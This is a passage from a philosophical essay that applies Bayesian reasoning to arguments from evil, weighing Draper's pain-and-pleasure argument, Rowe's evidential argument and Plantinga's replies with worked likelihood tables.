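A theist can combine several theodicies, with one for human cruelty, another for disease and another for animal suffering. The method allows this because it can average over any number of versions of theism. In the example, a single theodicy with a 20 percent probability given theism would remove HI's advantage if it made O certain, because the likelihood of O on theism would then be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.204. But that is a demanding condition, since O has a likelihood of only 0.2 even on HI. To make O certain, a theodicy would have to predict every detail of what we know about pain,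 and nobody has offered one that comes close to doing so.

### The conscious creatures that pain requires

Only a conscious creature can feel pain. If God would want conscious creatures and naturalism gives little reason to expect them, then their existence favours theism, and we have to ask whether Draper takes this evidence into account.

*Draper on Pain and Pleasure* (The Secular Frontier, 2014) notes that Draper's notation has no symbol for background knowledge, although this knowledge plays a crucial role in his argument. We can infer some of it from his reasoning. When he argues from hearts and lungs to feelings, he takes it as given that there are living bodies whose parts contribute to survival. He also takes it as given that there are sentient creatures, and asks what sort of pain and pleasure they will have.

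Take naturalism as the rival again, and suppose it gives the pattern of pain the same likelihood as HI does. We can then put the creatures back into the evidence:

| | On theism | On naturalism | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are conscious creatures | 0.8 | 0.1 | Theism, 8 to 1 |
| The pattern of pain, given such creatures | 0.01 | 0.2 | Naturalism, 20 to 1 |
| Both | 0.008 | 0.02 | Naturalism, 2.5 to 1 |

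The pattern still favours naturalism by 20 to 1 after we take the creatures' existence into account. But to judge all of this evidence together, we should use the combined ratio of 2.5 to 1.

An argument can legitimately treat conscious life as background knowledge if its prior odds already take conscious life into account. If theism and naturalism are equally probable before any evidence, learning that there are conscious creatures changes the odds to 8 to 1 for theism. An argument that takes conscious life as given should start from those odds, and multiplying them by 1/20 gives 2.5 to 1 for naturalism, as in the table.

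It would be a mistake to take conscious life as given when estimating the likelihoods and then use *intrinsic* probabilities for the prior odds. This would leave the existence of conscious creatures out of the calculation, even if everyone agreed that it was relevant. The odds would go from even to 20 to 1 against theism, giving theism a probability of at most 1/21, or about 5 percent. The evidence in the table allows a probability as high as 2/7, or about 29 percent.

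Draper's later argument from evolution and suffering comes close to this. *Objections to Draper's Argument from Evil* (Plantinga 2007) outlines Draper's argument as claiming that naturalism has less content than theism, is simpler, and has much greater predictive power for certain facts about suffering. The first two points concern intrinsic probability, and the third compares likelihoods. If those likelihoods take living, sentient things as given, no step of the argument counts their existence as evidence.

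Draper concludes only that theism is very probably false *other evidence held equal*. The existence of conscious life is part of that other evidence, so he has not made a mistake, but readers can easily forget the qualification.

Draper's definitions of understated evidence don't quite fit this omission, because they concern someone who cites a general fact and leaves out a more specific one. Here he cites the specific fact, the pattern of pain, and sets aside the more general fact that there are creatures to feel it. The Rule of Total Evidence covers both cases. An argument from consciousness that uses only the first row of the table gives 8 to 1 for theism, and an argument from evil that uses only the second gives 20 to 1 for naturalism, but each leaves out the evidence that the other uses.

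How much this matters depends on how surprising consciousness is on naturalism, which is again disputed. With the other figures in the table unchanged, the existence of conscious creatures and the facts about pain together favour theism if the likelihood of conscious creatures on naturalism is below 4 percent. Adding the brain's role in consciousness, with the earlier likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.9 for brain dependence, lowers that threshold to just under 1 percent, if the likelihoods for pain stay the same. If, as Oppy thinks, creatures with the right brains would be conscious anyway, then leaving consciousness out does little to weaken the argument from evil.

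Plantinga has a different way of granting Draper's comparison and keeping his faith. Silver (2002) says this approach depends on how well religious experience supports belief, and argues that the approach fails. Whether or not Silver is right, a theist who relies on religious experience as *evidence* must also take into account who has it and when.

### Moral evil and moral agents

Cruelty and injustice require moral agents as well as consciousness, and Draper himself takes the existence of moral agents to be evidence for theism. Suppose that, given conscious creatures, the probability that some are moral agents is 0.5 on theism and 0.1 on naturalism. Suppose also that adding the existence of moral agents doesn't change the likelihoods for the pattern of pain. The combined likelihoods are then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.004 on theism and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 on naturalism, so the evidence now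 favours theism by 2 to 1.

A critic of theism can then add what we know about moral agents, including the dementia, addiction and abuse that damage their freedom. If those facts are more than twice as likely on naturalism as on theism, given everything already counted, the evidence favours naturalism again. Since O may already include the suffering of someone with dementia, the critic should count only the damage to agency beyond that suffering.

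Draper examined this balance in *Cosmic fine-tuning and terrestrial suffering: Parallel problems for naturalism and theism* (2004), the article that contains his argument from moral agency. According to *Philosophical arm wrestle*, a Christian blogger's discussion of the article on Is There a God?, Draper thinks the fine-tuning of the universe for moral agents gives some people very strong evidence for theism over naturalism. He also thinks the amount of suffering on earth is strong evidence for naturalism over theism.

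The parallel extends to the best-known objection to each argument. A naturalist can answer the fine-tuning argument by appealing to many universes, but Draper replies that science has not shown that they exist or that their constants vary as the objection requires. A theist can answer the argument from evil by saying that God made many worlds, including better ones than ours, and was justified in adding this one as long as it contains more good than bad.

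Draper rejects the theist's version too. If the blog's account is right, he finds it hard to see why God would not at least move suffering people to heaven. This is a good reply, because creating another, happier world does nothing for people in this one. A parent who neglects one child can't defend himself by pointing out how well he treats the others. The theist still needs a reason for the suffering itself.

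Is There a God? reports that Draper judged the two arguments to be about equally strong, and quotes a 2009 interview in which he called the evidence ambiguous and described himself as an agnostic. He clearly did not treat the argument from evil as the whole of the evidence. He listed consciousness, free will and objective morality as evidence for theism, and suffering, religious diversity and the brain's role in consciousness as evidence for naturalism, which he thought also started with an advantage. His view has since changed.

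### Comparing God with a storyteller

In *Atheism and the Problem of Evil*, Draper (2025) argues that theism is very probably false all things considered. His target is "core theism", the view that an all-powerful, all-knowing and *loving* agent created the cosmos. Theism as defined here has a morally perfect creator instead of a loving one. One of Draper's two main arguments, the "decisive evidence" argument, is that a form of deism is at least as plausible as core theism and fits the relevant data much better.

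Draper had published a version of the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using aesthetic deism as the rival. That version has three premises:

1. Aesthetic deism is at least as probable intrinsically as theism.
2. Leaving aside what we know about how sentient beings benefit and suffer, the evidence does not favour theism over aesthetic deism.
3. Given the rest of the evidence, what we know about those benefits and harms strongly favours aesthetic deism.

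Aesthetic deism is therefore many times more probable than theism, so theism is very probably false, whether or not aesthetic deism is true.

Making aesthetic deism the rival to theism largely removes the problem about conscious creatures. A creator who wanted an interesting story would need characters, and would have as much reason as God to make conscious beings and moral agents. Suppose the likelihood of conscious creatures is 0.8 on both hypotheses, and the likelihood of the pattern of pain, given such creatures, is 0.01 on theism and 0.2 on aesthetic deism. The combined likelihoods are 0.008 and 0.16, which is the same 20 to 1 ratio as for pain alone. Taking conscious life as given therefore doesn't affect the comparison, because it favours neither hypothesis. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the probability of theism after considering this evidence is at most 1/21.

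Fine-tuning, beauty and order likewise don't favour theism over the storyteller hypothesis, since a storyteller would want a suitable setting. The most likely exception is free will, which Draper concedes might be more expected on theism. But he argues that we have little reason to believe in the relevant kind of free will unless we already believe in God, and that a storyteller might want characters whose choices were surprising, or who merely thought they were free.

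Swinburne would reject the premise about intrinsic probability. He thinks that a being who knows what is best will do it unless some other desire interferes, so aesthetic deism has to posit a bad desire that theism doesn't. Draper answers that believing an action is good is different from wanting to do it. If so, theism also needs an assumption about its creator's desires. Even if Swinburne is partly right, theism might still be less probable. If aesthetic deism started out five times less probable than theism, a likelihood ratio of 20 in its favor would still make it four times as probable as theism.

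How well aesthetic deism predicts the facts about pain is a harder question. Good stories usually contain conflict, and few end early with everyone living happily, so a storyteller has a reason to allow war and grief. But a storyteller has much less reason to allow toothache, or hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering before any human characters appeared. The need for conflict also doesn't explain why so much pain has a biological use, which was central to Draper's case in 1989. If the pattern of pain had a likelihood of 0.02 on aesthetic deism, the ratio would be only 2 to 1.

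Draper could reply that the storyteller doesn't need a reason for each pain, since a being who cares more about the story than about the characters has little reason to prevent it. He also suggests that theists help his case when they say that God permits evil for the sake of a universe governed by natural laws, because a preference for such a universe seems more aesthetic than moral. A storyteller who liked elegant laws might let evolution run its course, and useful pain would come with it. But this preference for laws is a detail added to aesthetic deism, so we have to weigh it as we would a theodicy, by asking how likely the storyteller was to have it.

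The conclusion of Draper's book concerns theism all things considered, so he can no longer hold other evidence equal. He has to answer arguments for God as well as present the case from evil, and he discusses ontological, cosmological and fine-tuning arguments and the argument from religious experience. A creator of any kind would explain why the universe exists or why it permits life, so cosmological and fine-tuning arguments may not favour theism over deism. Ontological arguments are a greater problem for Draper because their conclusion is that a *perfect* being exists. Religious experience might also favour theism, if the experiences were of a creator who loved people and not just of a powerful one.

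Cosmological and fine-tuning arguments matter more to the book's other main argument, which Draper calls "decisive priors". It compares theism with "anaxiarchism", a naturalistic hypothesis that Draper considers much more plausible than theism before considering the evidence. Anaxiarchism therefore only needs to fit the evidence at least as well as theism does. The invented numbers for creatures and pain would meet that condition, since they favor naturalism by 2.5 to 1. Adding moral agents would change the ratio to 2 to 1 in favor of theism, and Draper would then need further evidence, such as the damage illness does to moral agency, to make up the difference.

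## The charge that arguments from evil leave out evidence

Draper's argument from pain and pleasure starts from everything we know about the subject, but other arguments from evil start from much less. Plantinga thinks the philosopher William Rowe's argument, for example, uses a claim far weaker than what we know. Theists also complain that arguments from evil leave out a believer's own awareness of God, or the teachings of a particular religion. Both of these complaints apply to Draper's argument as well.

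### Rowe's two horrors

Rowe built his arguments around two cases. In one, a forest fire burns a fawn so badly that it lies in agony for several days before it dies. In the other, which happened in Michigan, a man raped, beat and strangled a five-year-old girl. Rowe first argued that no good we know of would justify a perfect being in permitting these evils, so probably no good at all would, and so there is probably no perfect being. (A perfect being is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good.)

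Critics attacked the step from "no good we know of" to "no good at all". Stephen Wykstra held that failing to see something is evidence against it only when we should expect to see it if it were there. If you look into a muddy lake and see no fish, you learn very little about whether it has any. By 1996 Rowe had come to think his argument was weak, and he replaced it with one that skips the disputed step.

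Plantinga (1998), in *Degenerate Evidence and Rowe's New Evidential Argument from Evil*, a paper in the journal *Noûs*, sets out the new calculation. Let G be the claim that there is a perfect being, and let R be Rowe's premise that no good we know of justifies such a being in permitting the two evils. Rowe gives G a prior probability of 1/2, based almost entirely on information that theists and atheists share. He gives R a likelihood of 1/2 if G is true. If G is false, R has a likelihood of 1, because Rowe words R so that it is automatically true when there is no perfect being for any good to justify. Then

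P(R) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4,

P(G | R) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 1/3.

Rowe points out that it doesn't matter much whether the likelihood is exactly 1/2, because R lowers the probability of G as long as R is less than certain on G. If its likelihood on G were 0.9, for example, the probability of G would fall from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

Plantinga sees no reason to set the prior at 1/2. Oppy adds, in *Rowe's Arguments from Evil*, that 1/2 is a poor way to represent having no opinion, since it implies that the evidence on both sides is equally strong. Both are right, but Rowe's likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 against G whatever the prior. Someone who starts 90 percent confident in G and accepts the ratio should end up about 82 percent confident.

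### Bare feet and lottery tickets

Plantinga's main objection is that anyone can produce any number of arguments like Rowe's. Suppose you are barefoot, and that this had a probability of 1/2 whether or not there is a perfect being. Then the claim "either there is no perfect being or you are barefoot" is true. Its probability is 1 if there is no perfect being and 1/2 if there is one, so by Rowe's arithmetic the probability of G falls to 1/3.

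In a lottery example, where the effect is even larger, Martha wins with one ticket out of 100. The claim "either there is no perfect being or Martha won" has a likelihood of 1 if G is false and 0.01 if G is true, which lowers the probability of G to just under 1 percent. But the claim "either there is a perfect being or Martha won" is also true, and the same calculation using that claim raises the probability of G to 99 percent.

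Two coins show what has gone wrong. Let H be "the first coin landed heads" and K be "the second coin landed heads". Each has a probability of 1/2, and neither affects the other. You see the second coin land heads but can't see the first. You therefore know that H or K is true, and

P(H | H or K) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

Yet P(H | K) is still 1/2, because the two tosses are independent. Someone who heard only that at least one coin had landed heads would be right to raise the probability of H to 2/3, but you would be wrong to do so because you know something more specific.

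In the two-factor formula, "H or K" favours H by 2 to 1. Given "H or K", K has a likelihood of 1/2 if H is true and 1 if H is false, so K favours not-H by 2 to 1 and the two ratios cancel. Plantinga calls evidence like "H or K" degenerate when the arguer has learned K and weakened it by adding "or H", where H is the conclusion he wants to support. This is an extreme form of understated evidence, because the arguer already knows K, which removes all of the support.

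Plantinga also gives theistic counterparts that are closer to Rowe's subject. One uses the claim that there is no evil that we *know* a perfect being would not permit. This claim must be true if a perfect being exists, since nobody can know something false. If it has a probability of 1/2 when G is false, it raises the probability of G to 2/3. Plantinga thinks that such arguments counterbalance Rowe's.

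But two arguments of the same form can differ in strength, depending almost entirely on the likelihoods they use. Many atheists would say that even if there is no God, we probably don't know that a perfect being would never permit these evils. If the likelihood of Plantinga's claim on not-G is 0.9, the claim favours G by only 1.1 to 1. Rowe's likelihood of 1/2 also needs a defence, and a theist may think it far too low.

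### Is Rowe's evidence degenerate?

Plantinga says that when we reflect on the fawn and the girl, we learn that we can't see how any good we know of would justify these evils (U, for "unseen"). He argues that R amounts to "either there is no perfect being or U", because R is automatically true if there is no perfect being, and if there is one, R is true only if U is. So Rowe has learned U and then weakened it by adding his own conclusion as an alternative, as in the barefoot argument.

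To get this result, Plantinga changes R slightly. Rowe says that no good we know of *justifies* a perfect being in permitting these evils. Plantinga thinks theists should concede only that there is no good we *know* to be the justification. For example, we have the idea of enjoying God's gratitude in eternal happiness, and for all we know that good is real and does justify God in permitting the evils. He adds that the charge of degenerate evidence also holds for Rowe's original wording.

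He also argues that a theist must reject the original wording, because all the goods in the actual world, taken together, form a known good that would justify God if he exists. This argument is less convincing, because we can refer to that total without knowing most of what is in it, just as we can refer to everything in a locked warehouse.

Rowe published a reply to Plantinga. Someone defending Rowe could accept that he should have used U and still deny that U is irrelevant to G. If G is true, R and U stand or fall together, so U also has Rowe's likelihood of 1/2. Rowe's wording makes the likelihood of R equal to 1 if G is false, but the likelihood of U could be lower:

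| Likelihood of U if there is no perfect being | Probability of G after learning U |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 40 percent |
| 1 | 33 percent |

In the first row, U is like being barefoot and has no bearing on G. Rowe's result appears only in the last.

We have reason to expect something in between, because a perfect being would not permit the girl's murder without a justification, so it matters whether any good we can recognise would provide one. Suppose there was an even chance beforehand that a recognisable good would justify the murder. Suppose also that a perfect being would permit a murder like this with a probability of 0.2 if a recognisable good justified it and 0.1 if only an unknown good could, and that without a perfect being its probability is 0.3 in either case. Given the murder, the chance that no recognisable good would justify it is 0.1/(0.2 + 0.1), or 1/3, if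 there is a perfect being, and still 1/2 if there isn't. Learning that no recognisable good would justify the murder therefore favours not-G by 3 to 2, whereas nothing links a perfect being's existence to your bare feet in this way.

Rowe's evidence is probably not worthless, but his calculation exaggerates its strength, since the likelihood of 1 comes from how he words the premise, not from anything about the murder. Oppy, following the philosopher Richard Otte, denies that the evidence is degenerate and calls it "partitioned" instead. That term seems fair, since it suggests that Rowe has split up what we know and used only part of it.

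If the shared background information includes the girl's murder, Rowe's prior of 1/2 already reflects it, and the only evidence he adds is our failure to find a justification. His calculation doesn't measure the force of the horrors themselves, which many people think are the main evidence against God. Plantinga himself says the calculation fails to represent the strength of the argument from evil, which he thinks gives some believers something to worry about.

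### Belief in God as part of the evidence

Rowe's background information includes only what theists and atheists share. Plantinga objects that quantum mechanics might well be improbable given only the facts that he and the physicist Stephen Hawking both knew, but that this would be no reason for Hawking to doubt it, because Hawking had more evidence. The Rule of Total Evidence supports Plantinga, because it requires each person to use all the evidence they have, whether or not their opponent shares it.

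Plantinga (1983), in *Reason and Belief in God*, rejects many atheists' assumption that any further evidence a theist has would have to be an argument. He illustrates the assumption with Bertrand Russell, who was asked what he would tell God if they met after his death and replied that he would say there was not enough evidence. Plantinga thinks belief in God can be "properly basic", which means that someone can hold it rationally without inferring it from other beliefs. When you see a tree, you don't infer that it is there from a description of your visual experience, but the experience still makes your belief reasonable. In the same way, Plantinga says, people who look at the night sky or feel guilty may find themselves believing that God made all this, or that God disapproves of what they did.

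Draper (1991), in *Evil and the Proper Basicality of Belief in God*, examines two ways of using this idea against arguments from evil. Plantinga called one of them the "highroad" reply. He starts from the point that a belief can be improbable given one known fact and still be probable on a person's total evidence. He then says that if belief in God is properly basic for someone, it is part of that person's total evidence. Its probability on the total evidence therefore can't be low, since

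P(G | G and everything else) = 1.

Draper answers that Plantinga's analysis treats everything in a person's evidence as certain. Suppose you seem to see your friend Susan across the street. You believe "I see Susan" without inferring it from anything, and it is probably true. Then you learn that Susan is out of town and has an identical twin. "I see Susan" was part of your evidence, but it is now probably false. On Plantinga's analysis, its probability should have stayed at 1.

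Draper suggests that each basic belief starts with a "basic probability", which comes from the experience behind the belief and is usually less than 1. Suppose seeming to see Susan makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is her. If the news about her trip and her twin favours the view that it isn't Susan by 50 to 1, the odds become 9 to 50, a probability of about 15 percent. The sighting still counts, since the probability would be lower without it, but the other evidence outweighs it.

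Draper admits that his analysis may have difficulties, but he is surely right that any good analysis must allow people to be wrong about what they seem to see. Otherwise, Plantinga's defence would protect every basic belief, including the belief that you see Susan, from every objection. Draper adds that the defence conflicts with Plantinga's own view that evidence or argument can defeat a properly basic belief.

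### Gratitude and anger

Plantinga's later reply is more modest. He imagines that he has written a letter trying to bribe a colleague, who passed it to the head of department. The letter disappears from the head's office. Plantinga had a motive and an opportunity to steal it, he had done such things before, and a reliable witness saw him near the office. But he clearly remembers spending the whole afternoon alone in the woods. While his colleagues can reasonably think him guilty, his memory makes it reasonable for him to be sure he is innocent. Similarly, a believer's awareness of God might outweigh strong evidence from evil.

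Draper accepts that this is possible and asks whether believers typically have experiences of the right kind. He compares theism with a view he finds in David Hume, that there is an all-powerful and all-knowing creator who is neither kind nor cruel. The size of the universe might make someone feel that there is a creator, but not that the creator is *kind*. Gratitude helps Plantinga more, because people often feel that they should thank God for his goodness when life is going well.

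But believers also have experiences of the opposite kind. Someone watching a child suffer may feel angry with God for allowing it, or abandoned by him. Plantinga regards this as a problem for a pastor rather than a philosopher, but Draper thinks such experiences are also evidence. He changes the example so that Plantinga also seems to remember stealing the letter, as clearly as he remembers the walk. Plantinga could then no longer rely on his memory of the walk, since his colleagues' evidence supports the other memory.

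Suppose that gratitude favours a kind creator over an indifferent one by 100 to 1, and that the facts about pain and pleasure favour an indifferent one by 20 to 1. Together they favour a kind creator by 5 to 1. If experiences of anger and abandonment favour an indifferent creator by 100 to 1, they cancel the evidence from gratitude, and the total evidence favours an indifferent creator by 20 to 1.

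This is a good reply based on the Rule of Total Evidence, since a believer who counts the gratitude has to count the anger too. But its strength depends on the believer. Some have never felt abandoned by God, and others may find that their sense of his goodness is much stronger than any feeling of abandonment and survives their worst experiences. Draper's argument has little force for them unless there is reason to distrust the gratitude itself. One reason might be that people feel thankful for good luck even when they don't think anybody caused it.

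### The bridge hand and the Siamese cat

Plantinga and Draper returned to the subject in their 2007 exchange, where Plantinga compares Draper's case against theism to a hand of bridge. You have no hearts among your thirteen cards, and you have seen your partner play the three of spades. Your partner turns out to have had no hearts either. Given what you had seen, this had only about a 1 in 520 chance of happening, but it would have been certain if your partner had been dealt only clubs and diamonds. That rival hypothesis also says less than your detailed belief about the cards, but you would be foolish to accept it, because you saw your partner play a spade.

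Another of Plantinga's examples is Maynard, an overweight Siamese cat who liked green beans. His liking them would have been much less surprising if he had been a Frenchman, but friends who knew him had no reason to doubt that he was a cat.

Plantinga thinks many theists may be in the same position. If theism is true, God would probably want people to be aware of him and would have given them a way to know that he exists. Many believers would then know it without inferring it from anything. So if theism is true, Draper's argument is not a problem for most theists. Plantinga concludes that Draper would have to show that theism is false before the argument could be serious.

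In his reply for Internet Infidels, Draper says that Plantinga has mistaken the aim of the argument. Draper was trying to show that theism is probably false, other evidence held equal, not that theists are irrational. He meant "other evidence" to include experiences as well as arguments, so he has not denied that somebody might have such evidence. He has set it aside, as the fingerprint examiner set aside the DNA, and it still has to be counted at the end. In the bridge and cat examples, we obviously have stronger evidence on the other side, but Draper says that this is far from obvious for theism.

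He also points out that many people, including agnostics and believers with doubts, don't think they already know whether God exists. It doesn't help to tell them that if God exists, some theists probably know it. This seems right. Someone who trusts a fortune-teller could say that if she sees the future, her clients know things that sceptics don't, but that would give nobody a reason to think she sees the future.

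People don't all have the same evidence. A woman with a vivid and lasting awareness of God should count that experience as part of her evidence. Her neighbour has only her report of it, other people's reports, and what he knows about when such experiences occur. The same facts about suffering could therefore leave theism probable for her and improbable for him without either of them breaking the Rule of Total Evidence.

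### What a particular religion leads one to expect

Few believers accept only theism, since Christians, Jews and Muslims also hold beliefs about human nature, God's plans and life after death. Some of these doctrines lead them to expect a world with a lot of suffering. According to Draper, Otte argues that evidence from evil may be a problem for people who accept theism alone but not for these believers, because their religions entail the facts that Draper cites.

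Perrine and Wykstra, in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, explain what is right about this. Let S be a detailed form of theism and let O be what we know about pain and pleasure. By Bayes' theorem,

P(S | O) = P(S) × P(O | S) / P(O).

If S entails O, then P(O | S) is 1. Since P(O) can't be more than 1, learning O can't lower the probability of S and will usually raise it.

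But this doesn't make S probable. Suppose that S starts with a probability of half a percent, and that all other forms of theism together have 49.5 percent. These invented numbers show what happens when we learn O:

| | Probability before O | Likelihood of O | Probability after O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed theism (S) | 0.5 percent | 1 | 1.9 percent |
| Other forms of theism | 49.5 percent | 0.01 | 1.9 percent |
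| No God | 50 percent | 0.5 | 96.2 percent |

The evidence makes S almost four times as probable as it was, but S is still very probably false. The probability of theism as a whole has fallen from 50 percent to 3.8 percent. S can't be more probable than that, because S can't be true unless theism is, just as there can't be a collie behind the door unless there is a dog.

As Collins said, enlarging a hypothesis with details that make it fit the evidence better lowers its prior probability. In Wykstra's example, a student infers that Wykstra is Catholic because he sometimes goes to Mass, and then learns that he takes communion every Sunday at a Protestant church. The student could explain this perfectly by saying that Wykstra is a secret agent whom the Vatican has sent to divide the Protestants, but the explanation would be implausible.

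No real religion entails everything in O either. For example, no scripture predicts the particularly painful flea infestation that Perrine and Wykstra say Perrine's cat had in the summer of 2012. A believer could say that such details are just as improbable on the rival view, but she would then be comparing likelihoods, as Draper does.

Draper finds a related mistake in philosopher Mark Murphy's reply to the problem of evil. Murphy suggests that a perfect God's reasons to promote his creatures' welfare would permit but never require him to do so. The suffering we see would then be no surprise. Draper objects that Murphy treats the likelihood of this suffering given both theism and the suggestion as if it were the likelihood given theism alone. The two likelihoods are about equal only if the suggestion is very probable given theism or makes little difference to what we should expect.

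### When a version does help

Perrine and Wykstra agree with Draper that believers can't escape his argument just by accepting a more detailed theism. But they think the added details can still show that he has underestimated how likely suffering is on theism itself. They call developing a general hypothesis into more specific ones "versioning".

Draper had already conceded that this is possible in principle. Perrine and Wykstra cite his example of life after death from *More pain and pleasure* (2004), a reply to Otte. If theism made an afterlife very probable, and theism with an afterlife made O much more probable than the hypothesis of indifference does, then his claim about O would be false. Perrine and Wykstra point out that the second condition is stronger than necessary. It would be enough if theism with an afterlife made O about as probable as indifference does.

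An afterlife probably meets the first condition, since a loving God would have a reason not to let people perish. It is much less clear that an afterlife meets the second. It would give God a way to make up for suffering, but that is no reason to expect him to cause or permit suffering, just as a hospital's generous compensation for accidents is no reason to expect more of them.

Perrine and Wykstra illustrate their own proposal with two imaginary physicists in about 1880. One thinks that matter is continuous, and the other thinks it consists of tiny grains. However finely they slice a piece of matter, they can always cut wherever they like. This seems to favour continuous matter, because if there were grains, the blade might have met one by now. Then Lord Rayleigh calculates that a film of olive oil spread over a pond is only about a billionth of a metre thick. If there are grains, they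 must be far too small for any blade to meet. The version of the grain theory to take seriously is therefore one with grains this small, and it makes the slicing results just as likely as the continuous theory does.

The weighted average for theism can change in the same way. Let V be a version of theism on which O is as likely as it is on naturalism. Suppose that V has a probability of 10 percent given theism, and that the likelihood of O is 0.2 on V and 0.005 on other versions. Then

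P(O | T) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0245,

and O favours naturalism by about 8 to 1. Now suppose we have further evidence that raises the probability of V, given theism, to 80 percent. The likelihood of O on theism becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.161, and O favours naturalism by only about 1.2 to 1.

This can happen even if the further evidence by itself favours neither theism nor naturalism. Suppose that its likelihood is 0.72 on V, 0.02 on other versions of theism and 0.09 on naturalism. Its likelihood on theism is then 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.09, the same as on naturalism. Someone who considered O and this evidence separately would call the evidence neutral and wrongly conclude that the total favours naturalism by 8 to 1.

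Perrine and Wykstra infer that we can't judge the evidence from evil first and leave the other evidence for later. This goes slightly too far. As with the knife and the cooking class, the order makes no difference if we judge the later evidence *given* the suffering:

| | On theism | On naturalism | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering (O) | 0.0245 | 0.2 | Naturalism, 8.2 to 1 |
| The further evidence, given O | 0.59 | 0.09 | Theism, 6.6 to 1 |
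| Both | 0.0145 | 0.018 | Naturalism, 1.2 to 1 |

Once we take the suffering into account, V is the most probable version of theism, so theism now leads us to expect evidence that V predicts. Perrine and Wykstra have found a real danger in Draper's phrase "other evidence held equal". A reader may add the other evidence later as if it had nothing to do with suffering, although the phrase doesn't require this mistake.

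The further evidence can't be the suffering itself, because that would count the same facts twice. A Christian might point to the historical testimony about Jesus, whose followers believed that God shares in human suffering and will one day end it. But a naturalist could answer that people who suffer are likely to develop such beliefs whether or not they are true. If the testimony had a likelihood of 0.5 on naturalism instead of 0.09, the last row of the table would favour naturalism by about 7 to 1. Oppy similarly argues that an afterlife, fallen angels and goods beyond our understanding each add to what the theist has to believe, and so make theism less attractive unless something other than suffering supports them.

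### How much does Draper leave out?

Perrine and Wykstra also say that Draper describes too little of the evidence he claims to use. They are responding to a later version of his argument, in which two long-lived aliens, Natty the naturalist and Theo the theist, watch life evolve on earth. By the time the first animals that can feel pain appear, the aliens have seen many plants wither and die young. Natty predicts that these animals will do about as badly as the plants. Theo is less sure, since God might treat creatures that can suffer differently. Natty turns out to be right, and Draper says this happens again at later stages.

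Perrine and Wykstra reply that what we know about good and evil would fill an encyclopedia, and that Draper's generalisations would take up only a paragraph or two of it. Draper doesn't say, for example, what percentage of young ants die compared with young fawns, or how many minutes of intense pain most people have compared with minutes of pleasure. They conclude that we can't say whether naturalism fits the facts better.

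Draper is making the argument, so he has to support his estimates. But a summary is a problem only if the details would change the result. An exact count of dead ants might help either side, and nobody has given a reason to think it would help theism in particular. The complaint would be stronger if Perrine and Wykstra named known facts that Draper's summary leaves out.

Draper says that goods which seem to fit theism better, such as our ability to enjoy beauty, belong with the other evidence and not with the data of good and evil. But if he removed every such good from those data, his claim that naturalism fits the rest better would be close to a tautology. He can avoid this by including the pleasure we take in beauty in O, his statement of the data about pain and pleasure, or by counting it later, given the facts about pain. Either way, the total evidence has to include it, and his conclusion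 about theism depends on how much it weighs.

Perrine and Wykstra prefer a moderately sceptical theism, on which God often acts for the sake of goods too deep for us to understand, although we can slowly work out some of his purposes. This would explain why we can't see a justification for the murder in Michigan, so it is a good answer to Rowe. It is a weaker answer to Draper, because if we can't tell what God is aiming at, we have no reason to expect the pattern of pain we observe, whereas Natty has one. Perrine and Wykstra accept that a more extreme scepticism would make theism more vulnerable for this reason, and they hope that a moderate version can make some predictions. Until it does, it is hard to see how it would raise the likelihood of O very much.

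Draper's 2025 book has a chapter on versioning. He considers Christian doctrines, sceptical claims and speculations about God's reasons for allowing suffering, and concludes that none of them helps the core theist. Part of this is arithmetic, since if core theism is very improbable on all the evidence, so is every version of it. But versions can raise the likelihood of suffering given core theism, so Draper first has to show that no well-supported version raises it enough. The rivals to theism that he discusses have versions too. For instance, a deist could add that the creator enjoys tragedies, and a theist could then ask how probable that was before we looked at the suffering.
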